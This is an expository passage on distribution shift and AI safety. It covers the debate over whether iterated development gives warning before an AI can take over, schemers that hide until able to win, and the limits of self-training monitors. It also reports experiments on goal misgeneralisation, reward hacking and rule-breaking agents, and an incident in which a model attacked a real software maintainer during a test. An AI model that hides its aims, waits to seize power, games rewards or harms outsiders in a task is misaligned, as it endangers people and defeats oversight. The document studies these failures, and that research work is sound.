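Suppose the engineers' diagram includes the support account and the route length but nothing about the search box's software. Then no intervention on their list would make it possible to approve invoices through the box. If they built a simulator from the diagram and ran both versions under every listed shift, they would see no use of the database command, so their measure would not reflect the new version's knowledge of it.

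Richens and Everitt note that a complete set of variables always exists, but engineers have to write that set down and can't just assume it, as a mathematician can. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, but acknowledge that an advanced agent may have very different concepts.

After an accident, the engineers can add a variable for the software. They can then describe the shift, replace the outdated software and test later versions in networks that still have it. This helps prevent the same accident from recurring, but it does not answer the objection that the diagram contained no warning of the first one.

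The engineers might instead include a placeholder from the start, such as "the search box does something other than look up invoices". They can do this without knowing what else the box does, and the placeholder might prompt them to restrict the box or inspect its code. It would help them predict the agent's behavior only as far as anyone can infer how an agent responds to an unspecified change.

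### What past behaviour can rule out

Engineers who know the whole diagram, its probabilities and the agent's policy can calculate the harm exactly. If every network had a six-click route, the new version's violation rate would be 100 percent. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives a framework for evaluating policies under specified shifts. It also handles an unknown shift, provided someone supplies the possible domains, by tracking the probabilities of those domains as well as of the possible states.

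Engineers usually know much less. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions an observer can rule out after a shift if they have seen only the agent's decisions before it and their outcomes. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and always makes the decision it expects to be best.

In one example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B, and the result also depends on blood pressure. In training, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, A works for half and B works for all. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The 40 percent who would have had good blood pressure anyway contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B's average advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent respond to A and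 B once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that B's advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

If 80 percent of the training patients had good blood pressure and the success rates were the same, the range would be 0.2 to 0.6 and the observer could rule out A. Without further assumptions, and when the decision doesn't affect the variable in question, this can work only if the new situation already makes up more than half of the training data. An open support account appears in only 5 percent of the invoice agent's episodes, which is too few. The engineers can do better if they know that the networks with an open account are otherwise like the rest, or if they run experiments in which they open the account themselves.

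Bellot and colleagues proved that if the agent learns only that some variable's mechanism has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. Engineers can therefore use the placeholder to state that a shift may occur, but not to bound what the agent will do.

The bounds also depend on knowing the AI's goal. Suppose a patient's good measured result also satisfies the AI's goal with a probability of at least 0.9. The lowest possible advantage for B then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to the measured result, it falls to −1, the lowest value on the scale. Goal-environment ambiguity creates this difficulty, because two goals that match perfectly in training may have no known relation after the shift.

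To get beyond such bounds, engineers have to find Γ(σ) by running the agent under the shift. Even 20 yes-or-no variables give about a million combinations to try. If an input is dangerous, they would also have to fake the opportunity it presents, which adds another intervention to σ that the agent may detect.

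## Whether many small steps remove the problem

Faking a dangerous opportunity is hard, but developers might not have to go straight from harmless tests to real opportunities. They could make each new system slightly more capable than the last, give it slightly more freedom, and fix any problems before continuing. This idea was central to a 2025 dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue against building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

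### Before and After

The book divides AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people try to change its goals. In the second, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers can learn by trial and error only in the first period, but what they learn has to hold in the second. This is Carlsmith's move from safe to dangerous inputs, applied to AI development as a whole.

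The book's online resources, assembled by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, include an example about a co-worker called Bob (not Carlsmith's friend). You are considering making Bob the dictator of your country, so you first make him the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. People in the town are watching him, and if he behaves badly they can beat him up and deny him the real job. Once he runs the country, he can order the army to intimidate parliament. He never had that option in the town, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of whether he would use it.

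Like Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares consider faking the real chance. They object that predicting how the AI will think when the chance is real from how it thinks in the simulation would depend on an untested theory of how it thinks. They grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt in conditions they could not test, as with some space probes, but attribute this to a depth of understanding that AI researchers don't have.

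### Barak's answer

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the book's picture is too binary. He sees no single moment that separates Before from After, because capabilities have grown fast but continuously and different skills pass the human level at different times.

Barak's version of the story has many generations of Bobs. The early ones do the work of an intern, later ones manage teams, and later still a Bob may be the real mayor of a town and then govern a province. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other tasks. Barak considers this possible but very unlikely.

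Barak also argues more generally that researchers who have dealt with problems A₁ to Aₙ next face Aₙ₊₁, so they never have to generalise from a chatbot that gives away a drug recipe to an AI that takes over the world. He cites a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. If a company releases six models a year at that pace, each can handle tasks about 26 percent longer than the last. Meanwhile, people are using AI for defence and safety research.

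*Continuity Assumptions*, an earlier online essay, explains why intermediate systems would help. Some of them should be "proto-deceptive", meaning that they try to deceive people but do it badly. Researchers could catch and study these systems before encountering any that deceive well.

Barak still doesn't expect AI to be safe by default. He thinks current alignment methods won't scale, and that AI systems deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure could cause damage up to human extinction if they all turned malicious at once. But he wrote that if people lose, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all", as he expects a long series of failures first, with the harm growing roughly exponentially.

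### Whether the last step resembles the earlier ones

Yudkowsky answered in the comments under Barak's post that continuous motion between Before and After "does not change the need to generalize across them". He complained that readers kept mistaking this for a claim about sudden jumps in capability. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Clara Collier took the argument to depend on such a jump, as did the philosopher Will MacAskill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their objections in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and replied that the argument does not depend on a jump.

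Small changes can lead to very different outcomes. One commenter compared the situation to exponential growth, which dies out if the growth factor is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Suppose an escaped AI controls 1,000 computers and keeps hacking into new ones while owners disinfect the old ones. If its total falls by 1% each round, it has about 7 computers left after 500 rounds, but if the total rises by 1% each round, it has about 145,000. People can recover only in the first case, even though the two AIs may be almost equally good at hacking.

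Another commenter observed that Barak seemed to accept the need to generalise and to be arguing that researchers would be able to. Even if Barak is right that every step is small, the step at which failure becomes fatal would still have to succeed on the first try. The two sides disagree about how far the earlier steps prepare anyone for that one.

Another participant was more optimistic. Conditions where mistakes kill you differ from conditions where they don't, but the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, Yudkowsky has shown that there is a difference, but not that it is likely to make alignment fail.

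The logic is sound, but the example also shows that the optimist needs a theory of how the system works, to tell which differences matter. Engineers have such a theory for machines, so they know that the hemisphere hardly ever matters and that the voltage does, because American sockets supply about 120 volts and Australian ones about 230. For AI, an obvious candidate for a difference that matters is whether the system can take over, since a system that can has much more to gain by trying than one that can't. In reply to the Australia example, another commenter found it hard to see how tests of systems that can't take over could stand in for tests of systems that can, and admitted that the two sides might just have different intuitions.

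### A system that waits for good odds

The researcher Nina Panickssery pointed out that the chance of a successful takeover could itself rise smoothly. A participant in the thread gave the example of an AI whose chance of success rises by 1 percentage point a day, and which makes its attempt when it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and attempts the takeover on day 23. Its behaviour changes abruptly although its chances grew smoothly, so it breaks the sensitivity condition, as the invoice agent did.

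A careful company might try to provoke the attempt early. If it can convince the AI that its chance of success is 5 points higher than it really is, the AI will act on day 18, and the company has an 82 percent chance of surviving and learning from the attempt. But if the AI waits until it is 99 percent sure of success, the same trick makes it act only when its real chance is 94 percent. The company doesn't know the AI's threshold, so it doesn't know how dangerous the experiment is.

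Barak objected that the example treats the AI as a single entity that cares only about escape and takeover. A system with hidden aims would probably pursue some of them in smaller ways first, and there would be many copies of it. If 500 copies each try something with an independent 1 percent chance of detection, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one gets caught. This is a good reason to expect warnings from systems that try things, but it does not apply if all 500 copies calculate that waiting is better and so attempt nothing.

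Barak also doubts that a model would hold off so that a later model could take over, since it would have to care only about taking over the world and identify with its successors. A much weaker attachment could be enough. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of taking over today, and its successor will have a 90 percent chance, but only if no failed attempt has alerted people. Suppose also that the model values its successor's victory at a fraction s of its own. Leaving aside everything else it cares about, acting now is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.9s, so waiting is better whenever s is above about 0.11.

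If the successor's aims have nothing in common with the model's, s is 0 and the model acts now. People then have a 90 percent chance of surviving a warning. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether hidden aims stay similar from one generation to the next. Barak agrees that researchers need to study whether AI systems have this kind of affinity for one another.

### Schemers that hide before they can win

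AI safety researchers call a system a schemer if it behaves well during testing in order to gain power later. *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, is about a strategy for handling such systems. Greenblatt described a difficult case in the comments under Barak's post. Suppose schemers share enough aims to cooperate and can reliably avoid detection above capability level X, but takeover only becomes possible at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

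Suppose that, on some scale of capability, schemers learn to hide at 40 (X) and become able to win at 100 (Y), and that each generation gains 5 points. Eleven generations, from 45 to 95, fall between X and Y. If all eleven pass every test, hidden schemers and honest systems would produce the same record, as with the laboratory's 300 clean tests. Smaller steps would not help, since steps of 1 point would only produce 59 clean records instead of 11.

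Schemers below X may be poor models of those above it because they differ in the skill that matters. Schemers just below X are more similar but hard to find. If a training method appears to stop one of them from scheming, researchers can't tell whether it removed the scheming or made the system slightly better at hiding it. Greenblatt suggests trying to create schemers whose aims are not allied with those of other AIs, so that they are more willing to take risks or accept deals.

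He calls his example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and he broadly agrees with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance. Barak accepts that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he still expects useful findings, even if the finding is that the problem gets worse with scale. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming was less hopeful. He or she expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, which would look like progress.

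This complicates a common complaint that the book's claims can't be tested. Barak calls its outlook anti-empirical because Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss any good result as coming from Before. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly argues that they offer no testable theory. Barak's prediction is easier to test, since visible and growing failures would support it. If no failures appear, however, either alignment has worked or the system is successfully hiding its misalignment, and in Greenblatt's example no amount of good behaviour would show which. Still, when Barak asked sceptics what would change their expectations, one commenter named near-zero failure rates on safety tests that current models are capable of passing.

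#### Steps that are small but fast

How much people learn at each step also depends on how long the step lasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, told Barak that he too expects fairly continuous progress, but too fast to leave much room for warnings. He would be more hopeful if he expected AI systems to take over their company's data centre and get caught several times before one could take over for good. Mowshowitz thinks that even the "slow" progress of recent years effectively allows only one try, though with many clear warnings beforehand.

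Suppose it takes six months to investigate a failure and correct its cause, and a new model appears every two months. Three more models will have come out by the time the correction is ready. The steps are as small as Barak says, but the researchers are always correcting a model that is three steps old.

Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AI to pass very quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. Ladish thinks people may therefore have time to use AI systems that are not yet far beyond them for alignment research. Mowshowitz calls this a major source of hope.

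### Letting each generation align the next

In a separate online discussion, a critic of the book extended this hope to a chain of AI systems. People would align an AI only a little more capable than they are, that AI would build and align a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so nobody would have to align a system vastly smarter than themselves. In the critic's example, if superintelligences are building giant solar collectors around the Sun in 2035, people won't be able to check their work, but slightly weaker superintelligences will.

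The critic anticipated the objection that splitting one huge distribution shift into many small ones merely hides it. They replied that as AI systems do more work that people can't evaluate, the systems also do more of the evaluating. To start this process, people would need an AI they could trust with research tasks lasting about a year.

An opponent replied that alignment might be lost along the way. If alignment has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step and losses are never repaired, it has an 82 percent chance of surviving 10 steps and a 36 percent chance of surviving 50. If people or other AI systems catch and repair half of the losses, the chance of surviving 50 steps rises to about 61 percent. But repair becomes harder once a misaligned system is in charge of training the next one, and another commenter on Barak's post argued that people would get no further chances after losing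 once.

The opponent also doubted that each alignment problem resembles the one before. If researchers learn to stop a model from inventing facts by detecting when it doesn't know the answer, the model becomes a better overseer in general, but this hardly helps it deal with sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. A system that can tell whether a chatbot's answer would offend someone has little practice at judging whether a new drug would harm patients. Computer security is a discouraging precedent, since programmers have been fixing holes for decades while new features keep opening others.

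The critic and the opponent disagreed partly about what alignment is. If it is one simple disposition, such as a sincere wish to follow instructions, a system might carry it from one task to the next. But a system whose alignment consists of many separately learned corrections may need new ones at each new level of capability.

A chain of small steps could preserve alignment perfectly, by some fixed measure, and still end badly. A participant in the Barak thread imagined a weak model that does mostly helpful things, although its values differ slightly from humanity's. A much stronger model with equally close values might remove people altogether, because it can push the small difference much further. Others in the thread pointed out that this is a separate problem, usually called the fragility of value.

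The critic conceded that the chain can't start unless the first trusted AI is honest. A system might behave well on research tasks that people check closely and badly on similar tasks that it thinks they won't check. The chain therefore addresses the worry about one vast shift, but the worry about scheming remains.

### What gradual domain adaptation guarantees

Researchers in domain adaptation have studied mathematically whether a learner can adapt to a large shift in small steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) study a method called gradual self-training in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. A classifier trained on labelled source data receives unlabelled data from a series of intermediate distributions that lead to the target. At each step, it labels the new data and trains on those labels before moving to the next distribution.

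One test of gradual self-training used American high school yearbook photos, with the task of telling male from female students. A classifier trained on 2,000 photos from 1905 to 1935 was right on 98 percent of other photos from those years, but on only 75 percent of photos from 1969 to 1973. Training it further on its own labels for the later photos raised accuracy on them to 77 percent. Accuracy rose to 84 percent when it first trained on its own labels for 14,000 photos from the years between, in chronological order.

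The method relies on a margin, an empty band on each side of the boundary between the two groups. If no photo moves further than the width of the margin in one step, every photo stays on its correct side and gets the right label. Retraining then restores the margin for the next step. This can work even if source and target have no common support, as with the Portuguese mail, where importance weighting failed.

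Small steps help only if each new example is similar to earlier ones. A small change in the overall mix is not enough. Kumar and colleagues found that gradually mixing in more photos from the target period did not help, because each of those photos was still just as unfamiliar. The same may be true of AI deployment. A company could raise the share of tasks that offer a real chance of takeover from zero to one in a million, and later to one in a thousand. Averages across all tasks would change very little at each step, but the first such task would still be unlike anything before it.

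#### Errors that multiply

With unlimited data, Kumar and colleagues' bound on the target loss after T steps is

target loss ≤ β^(T+1) × source loss, with β = 2/(1 − ρ/m),

where m is the margin and ρ is the furthest that any example has to move in one step. The bound requires ρ to be smaller than m. If examples move half the width of the margin, β is 4.

Suppose the loss grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. After ten steps it has grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a loss of 0.001 has become 0.058. After 20 steps the formula gives more than 3, which is uninformative because this loss never exceeds 1. The theorem's own factor, β, is at least 2 however small the steps are, so its bound after ten steps is at least 2,048 times the source loss. Dividing the same total shift into more steps therefore weakens this guarantee.

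Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss doubles every two steps, a factor of about 1.4 per step, even with unlimited data. The growth is therefore not just a weakness of the proof. At that rate, a loss of 0.001 reaches 0.5 within 20 steps. The classifier trains on its own wrong predictions as if they were correct labels, so each round of mistakes leads to more.

But errors don't always compound. If a perfect boundary exists at every step and data are unlimited, a classifier that starts with zero loss stays at zero. Kumar and colleagues also proved that when each group forms a round, bell-shaped cloud, a classifier that starts out nearly optimal can end up optimal.

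#### Errors that add up

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

target error ≤ source error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where Δ is the average distance between neighbouring distributions and n is the number of unlabelled examples at each step. Suppose the source error is 0.02, and there are ten steps of length 0.005 with a million examples each. If the missing constants are all 1, the bound is about 0.08.

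TΔ is the length of the whole path. With 100 steps of length 0.0005, the path is just as long, but T/√n rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the bound rises to 0.17. So there can be too many steps as well as too few. In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the target error first fell and then rose as they added steps. The shortest path is also best under the theory, and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) recommends it when learners can construct their own intermediate steps.

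This improvement depends on limits to how steeply the classifier's output and the loss can change. Under those limits, the error of a source classifier that is never adapted also rises by at most a constant times the direct distance from source to target, which is never longer than the path through the intermediate steps. The theorem therefore shows that adapting in small steps need not compound errors, but the evidence that it works better than not adapting comes mainly from experiments. An agent that switches abruptly from filing invoices to opening the panel exceeds the limit on steepness.

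### What the theorems need at every step

The closest parallel in AI safety is a monitor that labels an AI's work as honest or scheming. Each step is a new generation of AI. Developers start with labelled examples from an early generation whose schemers were easy to catch, and the monitor then trains on its own labels for later generations.

Kumar and colleagues' bound is useful only if some rule separates honest work from scheming work well at every step. Suppose honest work has a suspicion score of 0 and scheming work starts with a score of 1, which falls by 0.1 with each generation. Every step is small, but by the tenth the two groups look identical. If they are equally common, no monitor can do better than a coin toss. Greenblatt's level X is the point where this happens. Wang and colleagues' bound would still be true, but the path would be so long that the bound would allow a 50% error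 rate.

Kumar and colleagues also assume that the proportions of the two labels stay the same. This assumption would fail for a monitor that sorts situations into safe and dangerous, because more situations become dangerous as the AI becomes more capable.

Both theories treat the series of distributions as given, so neither the target nor the steps towards it depend on the learner. Here the learner is the monitor, and a schemer's behaviour does depend on it. If developers reward the next generation for passing the monitor, they push it towards any work that the monitor labels honest, including dishonest work that it mislabels. The series of distributions then depends on the learner, as in performative prediction.

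Finally, the learner needs examples from every step, including the target. The examples can be unlabelled, so this requirement is weaker than that of most methods for missing support. But somebody still has to collect them, and examples from After come from situations in which the AI really could take over. Developers might use simulated examples instead, provided that the AI doesn't recognise them as tests.

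Most of the theorems' conditions would hold for an AI that makes honest mistakes. If an invoice agent misreads foreign currencies, the errors appear in its logs, change gradually as it improves, and don't depend on who reads the logs. Barak's argument is well supported for failures like this. A system that hides its aims also produces plenty of data, but the data look like an honest system's, and the difference that matters may not appear until the last step.

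Developers could try to replace the monitor's guesses with real labels by training some systems in each generation to scheme and checking whether the monitor catches them. That would prevent errors from compounding unnoticed, at least for the kinds of scheming that people know how to produce. It would not show how well the monitor detects schemers that hide in ways nobody has thought to train.

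## What experiments show

Developers can safely study smaller changes before any system is able to take over. Some experiments vary an agent's surroundings, some vary how much training it has had, and others vary the information it has about its situation. Only the experiments on training come close to testing a shift caused by growing capability, although people often cite the others as evidence of one.

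### New surroundings for the same agent

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, the game in which the agent runs past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) introduced this test and gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The reward in training fits both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall, so the aim the agent learns depends on the kinds of rule its training method tends to find. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't help. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels and still headed for the wall.

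A little variety in the training levels does help. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. But the engineers had to know to vary the coin's position. In another fix, from *CoinRun*, the agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward there, and it went for the coin. Like gradual self-training, this method requires unlabelled examples from the target distribution.

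*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), by Plaut's group, tested rules that have an agent ask an expert for help when it is uncertain. The group recorded how confident the agent was in each action during training. In new levels, the agent asked what to do whenever its confidence fell below a cutoff, such as the 20th percentile of the recorded values. These rules always beat having no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, but the agent often started asking only after it had made its mistake. The group's simple time-based rule for asking for help, which did better than sophisticated shift detectors, has the same weakness because time has to pass before it takes effect.

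#### Predicting which aim an agent will have

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's aims in new situations can be predicted from its training. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and others learned one goal and then another. Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 mazes for each pair.

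The agents' preferences between objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of an agent choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the pairs that Brown and Young had left out of the calculation.

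The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still valued features of their first goal after a second stage of training that no longer rewarded those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new goal's other features. Brown and Young built a model with a few variables that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, including kinds of history the model was not fitted to.

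This weakens the pessimistic reading of goal-environment ambiguity, because researchers can learn which goals training favours. The agents were very simple, though, and were no more capable in the tests than at the end of training.

#### Language models built to generalise badly

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a language model that generalises badly. They taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first, the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from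 40 percent to zero. The drop occurred because training had selected Alice, who refuses questions labelled B, and not because the model had lost knowledge.

They also analyzed a simplified version of this process, in which training changes only how often the model plays each character. They proved that characters earning less than the highest reward disappear, and that among those tied for the highest reward, any initial lead keeps growing. If two aims earn the same reward in training, the one that starts ahead therefore ends up further ahead, which fits Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist.

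Barzdukas and colleagues designed another model to improve only on the years it was trained on. Training it on questions labeled 2025 improved its answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027. Training it next on 2026 questions improved its answers for 2026 but not for 2027. Developers who retrained such a model in small steps, always on the latest data, would see it succeed in every year they had covered and fail in the next. Because the researchers built this behavior in, the result shows that the pattern is possible, not that ordinary training produces it.

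### More optimisation on the same task

Other researchers keep the task fixed and make the agent better at it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents slightly wrong rewards in simulated environments and varied how capable the agents were, for example by using larger neural networks. In one environment, an agent controls some of the cars where a side road joins a highway. The designers want short journeys, but they reward high average speed. Less capable agents merged with the traffic. More capable agents learned to stop on the side road and block the cars behind them, which kept the highway fast but made journeys much longer for the blocked cars.

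Pan and colleagues called such sudden changes phase transitions. The road, the traffic and the reward were the same for every agent, so the change resembles the invoice agent's switch from filing invoices to opening the panel. The designers could not have predicted it from the results for less capable agents. But the reward was wrong from the start, and they could have found the flaw by comparing it with actual journey times.

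Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a smoother decline. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. Smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimised a language model for the imitation's score and measured what happened to the gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, so that a larger d means stronger optimisation. When the model wrote n answers and the imitation chose the best, the change in gold reward closely followed

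R(d) = d(α − βd).

With reinforcement learning, it followed d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model, among other things.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the formula for choosing among answers, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, the gold reward has fallen to 0.75, while the imitation's own score keeps rising. The invoice company's reward model had the same problem.

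These experiments support different sides of the dispute over early warnings. Developers who kept measuring the gold reward could stop near its peak, but in the traffic example they would have seen no decline before the jump. Developers also need a trustworthy measure of what they want, and Gao and colleagues had one only because they chose a model to serve as that measure.

#### When the reward measures the work correctly

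A newer experiment removes the flaw in the reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on tasks where the reward accurately measured useful work but didn't depend on whether the model had permission for its methods. In one set of tasks, the model completes jobs using its own computing resources and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. Each task has a second version with a higher limit, so extra requests that break the rules in one version are allowed in the other.

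One copy of the model was trained on the reward alone. Another lost 1 point whenever the record of its actions contained a violation. In the table, a violation is profitable if it earned more than any permitted course of action could have. Work is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before training | Trained for reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, low limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
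| All violations, low limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done, low limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, high limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model had become better at the job and also far more likely to break the rules to do more of it. An engineer who looked only at the amount of work would see just an almost perfect improvement. Each percentage comes from 48 attempts, so the observed zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

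Reducing the share of training tasks that offered a profitable violation slowed this process but did not prevent it. After the same amount of training, the rate of profitable violations was 81.3 percent when every task offered one and 18.8 percent when a quarter of tasks did. But when Shen kept training on the second mixture, the rate reached 97.9 percent.

An agent that maximises its reward obeys the rules only if the penalty for breaking them exceeds the most it can gain by doing so. The invoice agent can earn 20 points through the panel and 2 without it, so the penalty would have to be more than 18 points. If a later version found a way to earn 200 points, a penalty of 20 would no longer be enough.

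Training with the penalty also improved behaviour beyond the training tasks. The model obeyed limits phrased in new ways and separate limits for each account, and it still used extra requests when it had permission. In new tasks where the approval rules changed partway through, it finished the work without a violation 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for the model trained for reward alone. In a different pair of models, trained only on software repair, the penalty reduced profitable violations on unfamiliar resource tasks from 45.2 to 27.4 percent. Adding the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules also helped only partly.

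The experiment strengthens the case that optimisation can make an agent both more useful and more dangerous, but it is less clear that the agent discovered new options. The original model already made profitable violations in an eighth of its attempts, so training mostly made it use a known shortcut more often. Shen also reports violations on tasks where the original model had shown none, but one such group had only 36 attempts at nine tasks, an average of four per task. A model that broke the rules in 30 percent of its attempts would show no violations in four attempts about a quarter of the time.

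The penalty also relies on a program that recognises every violation, but a program can check only rules that somebody has thought of. The experiment does not show whether the problem grows with model size. Shen suspects that stronger models could learn subtler violations but has not tested this.

### The same scenario with different information

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied an unplanned failure from July 2026, when it was running cybersecurity exercises with internet access switched on and the models' cyber safeguards switched off. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody came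 to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They returned to the moment just before the model submitted its code, when it was working from a summary of its earlier progress. They added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

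The model continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces of extra information. But after about four additions, when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced the number of attacks to 3 in 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this test also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

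A false belief therefore doesn't explain the attack well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, looking for reasons to carry on with its task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. However, the reruns really were simulations, and a model that noticed this might have ignored the additions for a good reason. That would not explain why it told the researchers that the attack would do harm.

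Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate study of incidents in its cybersecurity exercises, where a configuration error had connected models to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task history, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

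#### Comparing models

To find out whether the July incident was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models on them. In each one, the model had already failed several times to solve the exercise and could try to make progress by attacking an uninvolved outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which a model attempted such an attack, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

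| Model | Attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
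| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model might overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's record is weak evidence that its successors won't attack. OpenAI's next two models in the comparison attacked more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain both this increase and the one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

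This is some of the best available evidence for the safety researchers' fourth premise, that good behaviour is weak evidence when a system lacks the relevant options. But it doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them. GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is really affected.

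Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, and one plausible explanation is that the newer models are better aligned. In Anthropic's replication of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

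The newer models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs in the 100 exercises, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Suspicion could also make other models behave worse, if they think only that the targets are fake, not that their character is being tested, and so see no harm in attacking them.

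#### What the tests and monitors missed

In both studies, the usual checks failed without any model having to hide anything. Anthropic had tested its models before release, but never with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In dataset-shift terms, this situation was outside the support of the tests, and it arose because someone had misconfigured a network.

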